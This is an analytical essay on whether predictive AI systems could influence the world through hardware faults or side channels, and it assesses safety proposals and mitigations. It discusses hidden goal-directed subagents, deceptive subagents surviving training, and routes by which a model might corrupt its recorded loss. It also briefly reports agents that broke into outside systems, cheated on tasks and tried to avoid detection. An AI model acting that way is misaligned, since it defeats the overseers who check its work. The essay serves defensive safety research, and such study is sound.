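A model with no aims of its own might still act on its hardware if it simulates someone who has such an aim. Byrnes imagines a person who suspects that our world is a computer simulation, looks for evidence, and tries to hack into the reality outside. A learner that models this person in enough detail might predict the person's next step. If that step were a rowhammer attack on the learner, the learner might carry out the attack by simulating it.

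Byrnes thought the logic was fairly sound but was mildly optimistic. Developers could shelter the system from hostile agents, real or imagined, early in training, and a more mature system could learn not to simulate a possibly hostile mind step by step. In the design Byrnes had in mind, the predictive model also does only a limited amount of computation before other parts of the system take over.

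A more basic obstacle is that a plan achieves its goal only if its actions are carried out, a point Cohen and Hutter (2025) make about planning in general in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Suppose a model imitates a person who plans to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. The planning part of the model outputs a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails. The plan could take effect by itself only if its available actions were to write particular values into the memory of the machine running the model, and those aren't the actions of the human the model is imitating.

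Byrnes's simulated person has the same problem. Hammering memory inside the simulation would affect only simulated memory. To reach the real chip, the person would have to think thoughts whose computation happened to open one row of its memory thousands of times within a few hundredths of a second. The person would also need to know where the learner stored its data, and would have no obvious way to tell whether the attack was working. Even without these difficulties, a useful bit flip is unlikely.

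In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a stranger version, which Cohen and Hutter call the Cartesian Demon Argument. A predictor weighs many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting the data in case a predictor is simulating them. After a long series of correct broadcasts, these beings could insert a well-timed mistake that served their interests. A predictor that gave this explanation enough weight would repeat the mistake in its output. Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct.

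Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose our world from all the worlds worth influencing. A hypothesis in which the data come from one of those worlds, chosen the same way but without the beings, is simpler. In any case, the beings would influence people through the predictor's output, so they would not need a hardware fault.

### Would a planner inside the model know about the hardware?

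Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a system built only to answer questions would still need goals, because it must choose what information to acquire and which problem-solving strategies to use. He thought any process powerful enough to make these choices well would be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for a system that imitates humans. In their version, good prediction sometimes requires a goal-directed part, or subagent, that decides what to attend to. Most goals are easier to reach with complete control over humanity, so the subagent will try to gain control.

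They object that accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, which makes a long effort to gain power less useful. But their main reply is about what the subagent would believe about its own actions.

The first premise is that a goal-directed system must have beliefs about the consequences of its actions. This is reasonable for planned effects, but it limits the argument to them. Layzell's radio circuits made use of their surroundings without any beliefs, so a trial-and-error search could still retain a memory fault even if every other premise were true.

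The second premise is Occam's razor. If two models of the subagent's actions both fit its past experience and one is much simpler, the subagent is unlikely to take the complicated one seriously. In the simpler model, which Cohen and Hutter call Model N, the subagent's choices affect only the computation that produces the current guess, and nothing that happens afterwards matters. In Model M, the choices affect a physical computer on Earth, and may affect the rest of the world through side channels. Cohen and Hutter argue that Yudkowsky assumes Model M without stating it.

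The next premise is that the subagent's actions have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation ended. Before a subagent first exploits a side channel, its actions could have such an effect only by accident, which is very unlikely because engineers work hard to make chips do exactly what the program specifies. Model N therefore fits everything the subagent has experienced. A subagent that relies on Model N has no reason to look for a side channel, so it is unlikely to ever exploit one.

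The remaining premise is that Model N is much simpler than Model M. One objection is that the subagent already needs a detailed picture of the Earth to predict what people write, and the Earth contains the computer. Cohen and Hutter answer that to choose an action, the subagent must know what would happen under each option. A description of the Earth as it is covers only the option the subagent actually takes. To use Model M, the subagent would need an extra rule for changing the state of one particular machine to match each option. It could know that rowhammer exists, for example, without knowing that paying attention to the fifth word of a sentence opens row 812 of a memory bank.

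How much this matters depends on the length of the extra rule. In a common version of Occam's razor, each additional bit of description halves a hypothesis's initial probability, so a 30-bit rule would make Model M about a billion times less probable than Model N. Fitting fixed data would never change these odds, since both models predict the same experiences. But if the subagent began to see effects of its actions, and Model M assigned each one twice the probability that Model N did, 30 such observations would make the two models equally probable.

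A subagent might act despite odds of a billion to one if the potential gain were large enough. But when the goal is only to predict the next word, the gain can't exceed the current loss. If that loss is 2.3, the expected gain from acting on Model M is at most about two billionths.

Cohen and Hutter do not estimate the length of the rule, and it may be shorter than they suggest. A model that had read a description of its own software and hardware might need to learn little more than that it was the program described. People also act successfully on effects they have only read about. The claim about length seems the weakest part of the argument, and it gets weaker as models learn more about how AI systems run.

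Yudkowsky also points out in his essay that thinking is a physical process, so it affects the world. A spinning hard disk can move nearby objects by the width of a neutron, and such tiny disturbances can grow until they change the weather. He was criticising the idea of ordering an AI to have no effect on the world at all, which no physical system could obey. His point doesn't contradict the premise about visible effects, because these disturbances don't return to the computation in any form that a subagent could recognise. They are therefore incidental and leave Model N as good as before.

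Hardware errors are a better test, because they do return. A subagent on the worst server in the study by Ma and colleagues would have encountered wrong values regularly, but it could explain them by adding to Model N that some values are occasionally wrong. That is far simpler than adding a physical computer. Model M would gain an advantage only if the errors depended on the subagent's choices in a regular way. Rowhammer could produce such a pattern, but only if the subagent's choices already affected which memory rows the program hammered.

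Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a deceptive subagent would survive training. During training, its only useful action is to let an accurate imitation of a human pass through unchanged. A component that always outputs "yes" would do this equally well, so further training should erode the subagent or put its weights to better use. Behaving well wouldn't protect the subagent from these changes, because even an accurate guess almost never produces a gradient of exactly zero. A half-developed subagent would be even less likely to survive, since it would sometimes mistake training for real use and raise the loss. Cohen and Hutter put less weight on this argument than on the others because it depends on the network's design.

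A hardware fault could in principle protect such a subagent. In experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, a single corrupted gradient could freeze some of the weights. But the subagent would have to believe in something like Model M before it could cause such a fault deliberately.

### What models know about themselves

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models recognise anything about their own processing. They mainly compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. The comparison is a useful test of Byrnes's first step because a base model is close to a pure postdictive learner.

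Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models are about the next word while reading different texts. They used entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. A lower value means more certainty. For one post-trained model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. The first value is what a model would have if it were 99.7 percent sure of one of two words, and the second is like choosing evenly among nearly six.

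Chat answers might be easier to predict than web pages, so Asvin G. and Lindsey gave the model and four other assistants their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was more certain about its own answers than about any other model's. The base version of Llama showed no such difference, but it was reading answers from its post-trained version instead of text it had written itself.

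A test on OLMo-3, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training, avoided this problem by having each version read its own text. The base version again showed almost no effect. After training on example answers, the model recognised its own text, but only in the assistant's part of a conversation. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to text outside that part, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

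This doesn't clearly support Byrnes, because training on example answers is also next-word prediction on fixed text, and some self-recognition appeared at that stage. So training on fixed data can't be the only reason base models lack the effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this surprising and suggest a possible explanation. Training on one character's lines makes the model more confident about them, and even base models become more certain after a series of unsurprising words. These two tendencies could reinforce each other without the model having any concept of itself.

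Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They asked the model to choose a food and describe it, but inserted the words "Haggis is" at the start of its answer. They then asked whether somebody had written the beginning for it. Across five topics of this kind, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Next, they replaced the internal values stored while the model read the original question with values from a question specifically about haggis. The probability of "yes" fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the others. The model had apparently been comparing its answer with a stored intention.

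In a different test, described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a pattern representing a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal activity, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 answered yes in about 40 percent of trials with an injection and 42.3 percent without, so its answers gave no information about whether a pattern had been added. The post-trained version detected some of the injections and gave no false alarms.

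In a version of OLMo, this ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. After training on the better answers alone, which is ordinary prediction, the model still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. The ability depended on the contrast within each pair. The pairs can be fixed in advance, so a model can acquire the ability without acting in the world.

A model may have information that it fails to report. Base models have little practice at answering questions about themselves. In Gemma, removing the internal pattern linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some older Claude models did better on such tasks after training that made them less inclined to refuse. The most capable models in the study, Claude Opus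 4 and 4.1, had the strongest results.

The self that these models recognise seems to be mainly a character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes self-recognition as recognition of the Assistant, the character that post-training mostly shapes. A model can recognise that character's writing without representing a chip, a memory address or the record of its loss.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found evidence to the contrary. They trained a small language model on six sets of facts about famous people, one after another, replacing the people's names with random ones. The model's internal activity encoded the order of the sets. A simple classifier reading that activity could tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 percent accuracy, including names it had not seen before. After some extra training, the model itself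 could correctly report, about 80 percent of the time, the stage at which it had learned a name.

The training had not rewarded the model for recording this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained it for 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together. This didn't reward keeping the distinction either, but the classifier still reached about 63 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They suggest that gradient descent puts little pressure on a model to remove information that doesn't interfere with the task.

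This supports Hubinger's general point that a trained model can have properties that never improved its score. It also weakens any argument that a model fitted to fixed data can't contain information about its own training. But a trace of when the model learned a name is much less than a plan to use that trace, and the trace reflects the order of the data, which gives no information about the machine.

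These experiments tested what models recognise and report, so they don't show whether a base model ever pursues a goal. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were post-trained agents pursuing assigned tasks. As Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, they broke in over an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open, and they did not use hardware physics.

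## What follows for proposals to build safe passive learners?

The safety arguments in the main proposals for safe passive learners are based on the program as written. They therefore cover the nominal loss f, and apply to the computed loss F only if the machine does what the program specifies. That is usually a good assumption for digital hardware, but the proposals mostly don't justify it.

### Tool AI

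Holden Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" as a safer alternative to AI agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising the institute, which hoped to make a very powerful agent safe by designing its goals carefully. He put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90 percent, even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the safety argument.

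An agent calculates from a data set which action would maximise some quantity, then carries out that action. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result and the reasons for it. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. A tool like this isn't programmed to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

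Some critics replied that a tool would have to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool would take its dataset D as fixed and could recommend collecting more data.

This argument covers f. Calculating and acting are separate steps in the code, but the calculation is also a physical process, and Karnofsky does not discuss what happens if that process malfunctions. Suppose a route takes 50 minutes, or 110010 in binary, and a memory fault clears the leading bit. The machine then records 010010, or 18 minutes, and ranks the route above one that takes 30.

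The driver would probably notice the detour on the map. A tool that shows its reasons gives people some chance to catch a difference between f and F. They have no such chance when a training run compares millions of candidates. But people can catch only errors they know how to recognise, and the display does not show the machine's power draw or radio emissions.

### Bostrom's argument from the evolved radio

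Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raises two objections to tool AI. The first is that a powerful search may find a solution that meets the user's stated criterion in a way the user never intended. The second is that sophisticated software might also plan how to search, including what to explore first and how to use its computing power, and might find a plan that begins by acquiring more computers and removing people who could interrupt it. Displaying the final answer instead of acting on it would not prevent this, because the software would carry out the search plan before it had an answer to display.

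Bostrom uses Layzell's evolved radio to show how strange the results of even a simple search can be. Layzell also evolved a NOT gate that used an attached oscilloscope as a resistor, and some of his oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron plugged in nearby. Bostrom says that such circuits sensed these devices, which is too strong, because neither kind of circuit did anything with information about them.

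The radio supports the first objection well. Layzell rewarded circuits for producing a strong signal at a steady frequency, and radio waves from nearby computers met that criterion. The GPU programs that scored well by returning stored answers are a more recent example, and they were written by language models rather than found by blind variation.

The radio is much weaker evidence that a search over network weights would find a physical trick. Layzell's candidates were real circuits, built from parts with no fixed function, and an instrument measured their output. A network's weights are numbers that a fixed program multiplies and adds, on a chip designed to keep its physical quirks from affecting the results. Backpropagation also doesn't use the measured score.

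The radio also did not depend on a powerful search. Layzell's search was small by modern standards, and the freedom of the hardware mattered more. A stronger search can find rarer tricks. If one candidate in a million triggers a useful fault, a thousand random trials have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, and a million trials have a 63 percent chance. But more trials do not help if no candidate can trigger the fault.

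The radio is not evidence for the second objection, because Layzell's circuits had no plans. That objection depends on whether a search would produce a goal-directed hypothesis that treats the computer it runs on as something to act on. It applies more naturally to Karnofsky's tool than to a passive learner, because the tool's job is to compare plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore renamed such tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles" in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. A system that only estimates the next word has less need for a planner, though some researchers expect it to develop one.

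### Counterfactual oracles

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke designed the counterfactual oracle, published in 2017, to answer questions without any incentive to make its answers come true. After the oracle computes an answer, a random device occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it. The oracle receives a score only on those occasions, so it scores best by accurately predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer.

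Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if nobody hears a prediction, but a 95 percent chance if the oracle announces a risk above 50 percent. Ordinary scoring rates the answers 0.05 and 0.95 equally, because each is accurate once announced and has an average loss of 0.20. The counterfactual oracle's answer is scored only when nobody has read it, so the bank's risk is still 5 percent. The answer 0.95 then has an average loss of 2.85, so training favours 0.05.

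The design requires many questions for each score the oracle learns from. If the device erases one answer in 100, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Erasing answers more often would speed up learning but leave fewer answers for people to use.

The physical assumption is that erasing an answer removes all its influence. But the machine has already used power and time to compute the answer, and erasing the text doesn't undo the effects of that. If a trader with a power meter could tell high answers from low ones, depositors might hear of the danger even when the device erased the answer. An answer of 0.95 would then cause the outcome it predicts in the scored cases too, and its loss would fall back to 0.20.

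Keeping the answer from its readers also does not ensure that it is scored correctly. A memory fault that lowered the recorded loss for 0.95 would favour that answer even if nobody had seen it. The counterfactual oracle therefore protects against self-fulfilling predictions better than against differences between f and F.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio leads work on the most detailed of these proposals, the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. The system keeps many theories rather than one, and weighs each by its simplicity and how well it explains the data.

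Several features are meant to prevent a hidden agent from developing. Training changes only the system's own parameters, in a "purely computational" environment with a static data set, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can raise its reward by changing the world. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't easily follow a plan across them. A theory that includes a secret agenda takes longer to describe, which makes it less probable from the start.

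Each question should have only one correct probability, so that a hidden agent can't choose among equally good answers. A question that assumes something impossible doesn't meet this requirement. The probability of Y given X is P(X and Y)/P(X), which is undefined when P(X) is 0, and any answer would then satisfy the training objective. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting such questions, along with those whose assumptions are extremely improbable.

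These arguments concern the program. For example, because it has no memory, it should give identical answers to identical questions. A real machine still carries some physical state from one question to the next, such as its temperature or the contents of its cache. On a healthy digital chip, this state can change how long an answer takes and how much energy it uses, but not the answer. The argument about memory therefore holds for the system's answers, though not for all its physical effects.

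The paper's remark about tuning is less reassuring. It says that reinforcement learning could in principle choose the settings of training runs, but that each run's environment would still be static and "confined to the computer". Such an outer loop would respond to the scores the computer records, so if a fault made some of those scores wrong, the loop could favour a model because of the fault, even with static data.

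Another precaution is to ask the system what would happen if its answer were deleted immediately or had no influence. This changes what the system estimates, but the machine still has to compute the estimate in the real world.

### LawZero's safety theorem

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build an alternative to the leading companies' AI, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* acknowledges that a system built only to predict could still affect events if it had a channel for doing so. It compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then deliberately plays badly for Brazil. LawZero proposes training the predictor without ever rewarding it for the consequences of its answers, which removes the incentive to use such a channel but not the channel itself.

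*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version of the argument. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, which separate established facts from reports of what somebody said. Its training objective J measures how far its probabilities are from those that Bayes' rule would give for these records. J is 0 only when the two agree on every question.

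The paper calls training "consequence-invariant" if swapping possible futures that are equally likely in advance would not change it. In one example involving a predictor, a number moves up or down by one at each step. Its chance of moving up equals the probability the predictor publishes, as long as that lies between 25 and 75 percent, so any probability published in this range is correct. A predictor with an aim could steer the number to 10 by publishing 75 percent whenever the number was below 10 and 25 percent whenever it was above.

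A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer to 10. If it leans towards "up" at 5, it must lean equally towards "down" at −5, but steering to 10 requires leaning towards "up" at both. As the paper acknowledges, the condition doesn't rule out steering to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

Real training passes through many imperfect predictors, so the theorem is about how likely it is to produce a dangerous one. It groups predictors with similar values of J into bands and states that, at every step of training,

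P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These values are invented, and according to the paper, nobody can compute the real ones directly.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot that could cause severe harm only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure only illustrates the idea, because the theorem doesn't assume independence and a predictor with a hidden goal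 would not make its errors independently.

A hardware fault would affect this argument through C. The inequality is algebra, so it would hold for a faulty machine too if C described what that machine did. But the reason to expect a small C is that the written objective contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. The paper forbids any "algorithmic signal" that selects predictors for their consequences. A memory fault is not part of the algorithm, so a program could obey this rule while the machine running it favoured a predictor for a physical effect.

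Most faults would still be unlikely to make C large. A weak memory cell is unrelated to the thousands of coordinated errors that make a predictor dangerous, so a search that exploited the cell would probably just return a less accurate predictor. The exception is a planned effect, in which a predictor with a hidden goal causes a fault in order to protect itself. The predictors that benefited from the fault would then be the dangerous ones.

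The theorem also defines danger more narrowly than its name suggests. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the chance of a specified harm. In one of LawZero's examples, the predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that a recipe for a deadly toxin would work and a 30 percent chance that releasing that first estimate would cause harm, so the system withholds the estimate. The theorem likewise counts only the increase in the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, compared with never releasing an answer.

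But the machine computes an answer before the system decides whether to release it. Suppose the computation alone raised the chance of a power failure to 2 percent. That chance would be the same whether or not the system released the answer, so the measured increase would be zero and the predictor would not count as dangerous. To measure harm through the hardware, the right comparison would be with a machine that is switched off.

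The paper leaves empirical tests of the theorem to future work. It cites a 2026 study by Fornasiere and colleagues, which reports that language models recognise random noise applied to their internal activity. Hardware faults also disturb internal activity, so a model might recognise some of them. Causing a useful fault on purpose would require much more knowledge.

### Fixed data and backpropagation

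Fixing the data in advance prevents selected effects that work by changing what the learner later has to predict. This would stop the stock-price loop described earlier, even if the trader had a perfect power meter. The main drawback is that the model doesn't learn about anything that happens after its data were collected. Fixing the data also doesn't protect against errors in the recorded loss.

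A slower feedback loop can remain between versions of a model. Bengio and colleagues would let a new predictor's training data include the observed consequences of its predecessor's answers. If developers train the new predictor from scratch, they discard the old weights, so the effect those weights had on the data can't help preserve them. If developers start from the old weights, the new predictor may keep a behavior because that behavior helped produce the new data, much as the stock predictor did. The risk is small if few people see the answers, but it grows with the model's influence.

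Backpropagation protects well against a fault that affects only the recorded loss, and developers who would use it anyway get this protection with no extra effort. Fewer developers might use it by default if evolution strategies become more competitive. The protection is incomplete because a fault can also alter the values the program uses to calculate the gradient.

Developers lose part of this protection when they choose among finished runs or checkpoints by their recorded scores. The 2026 Scientist AI paper forbids choosing checkpoints by what happened after people used them, but permits choosing by measures calculated from the fixed data. In the earlier toy case, that rule would allow developers to choose x = 7.0, which has a nominal loss of 17 but a recorded loss of 0.

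Developers need such choices to find good training settings, so limiting their number is more practical than giving them up. Choosing the best of 1,000 runs provides at most about 10 bits of selection (log₂ 1,000), which is far too little to find a fault that requires 30 particular bits in the weights. Keeping the best fifth of a group 20 times in a row could provide up to 46 bits, because each round adds up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A few comparisons between independent runs are therefore much safer than a long process of copying and varying the winners.

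### Recomputing scores and correcting memory

Recomputing a score on different hardware is the most direct test of whether F equals f. It addresses selected effects that work through a false score. It also makes planned effects of this kind harder, because a model would have to corrupt two machines with different weak cells and memory layouts. If the two scores disagree, the program can use the worse one.

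Rescoring can take little extra compute, because a wrongly low loss matters only if the search selects that candidate. A search with 1,000 candidates could rescore only the winner, adding 0.1 percent to the compute used for scoring, and move on to the runner-up if the winner failed. It might still miss a good candidate whose loss was wrongly recorded as high. That would make the final model slightly worse, but it would not let a candidate win because of a fault.

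On the weakest graphics card in the GPUThor tests, an attacker could have flipped a bit of the stored loss in about one case in 700. If two such cards had independent weak cells, both losses would be vulnerable in only about one case in 490,000, and the flips would usually affect different bits. But two chips with the same number format share its quirks, so a network that relied on underflow would get the same score on both. Detecting this reliance requires a different number format or different software, and the developers then have to decide how much disagreement to accept as ordinary rounding.

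Error-correcting memory acts earlier, by repairing a flipped bit before the search uses it. This makes rowhammer much less useful, whether a search has stumbled on it or a model is planning it. It slows the computer somewhat, and it misses miscalculations and some triple flips. The recorded loss takes up only four bytes, so a program could also keep three copies in different memory banks and take a majority vote.

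None of these checks reduces incidental effects. A second evaluation uses more electricity, and a score can be correct whether or not the computation sent a radio signal out of the building.

### Isolating the machine and smoothing its power

Isolation limits the signals that leave the machine. Bostrom recommends surrounding a dangerous AI with metal mesh so that it can't send radio signals to nearby devices. Filters on the power supply can make it harder to infer the computation from the current. These measures limit leaks to outside observers, including planned signals, and could break a feedback loop that depends on such a leak.

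Shielding and filters can't make the leak exactly zero. If shielding makes a signal ten times weaker relative to the noise, an observer who averages many recordings needs about 100 times as many. Filters are imperfect too, as Layzell's soldering iron showed, though the same disturbance would probably not have affected a digital computer.

Smoothing the power draw mainly protects the grid, which is the strongest reason for doing it. It also makes the power draw less informative to an observer, though small variations may remain. Depending on the method, smoothing slows the computation somewhat, uses some extra energy or costs some money.

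Neither isolation nor smoothing protects the recorded loss from a fault inside the machine. Metal mesh around a computer doesn't stop neighbouring rows of its memory from interfering with each other. And a predictor is useful only if somebody reads its answers, so developers can't isolate it from the world completely.

### How much attention the hardware deserves

Many researchers would worry much less about effects through the hardware than about effects through a model's output. Byrnes, who supplied the rowhammer example, thought that even a proof that the predictor was safe would be a tiny step towards making a whole AI system safe. In the design he had in mind, other parts of the system choose actions, and he considered giving those parts safe motives a far more urgent problem.

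Recent incidents support this order of priorities. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. These agents could choose actions, and where the investigations describe how they escaped, they used ordinary software and network connections. Checking a test machine's internet access would probably prevent more harm than spending the same time looking for weak memory cells.

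One argument for including the machine in a safety guarantee comes from cryptography. Karnofsky quotes Wei Dai's fear that somebody will prove an AI design safe and then discover that the proof used the wrong definition of safety, as often happens with proofs in cryptography. Kocher's timing attack, a side-channel attack, recovered secret keys without breaking the mathematics, because the mathematical description left out how long the computation took. A safety theorem that leaves out the hardware could have a similar gap.

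The comparison with encryption is limited because encryption has adversaries who want the key and can measure the machine thousands of times. An ordinary training run has no such adversary unless an outsider attacks it or the model develops a hidden goal. People who think a hidden goal is likely therefore have much more reason to demand a guarantee about the hardware than people who expect only accidental faults.

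Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for powerful agents because the harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. The same argument could apply to a very capable predictor on imperfect hardware, but we know more about how the hardware could be exploited, including how often memory must be accessed before bits flip and how little memory the recorded loss occupies. For a network trained by backpropagation on fixed data, these facts make an accidental exploit very unlikely. They are less reassuring about a model that chooses its memory accesses deliberately.

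Developers can take the easy precautions before this disagreement is settled. Rescoring a selected checkpoint on another machine takes little time, and error-correcting memory is already common in data centres. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system, and hardware checks would fit into such a scheme. A guarantee against every physical effect would take far more work, and no computer that uses electricity could literally meet it. A more realistic aim is to guarantee that physical effects don't influence which model the search keeps. This guarantee deserves the most effort when developers train by trial and error, copy the winning models over many rounds, or score candidates with physical measurements.
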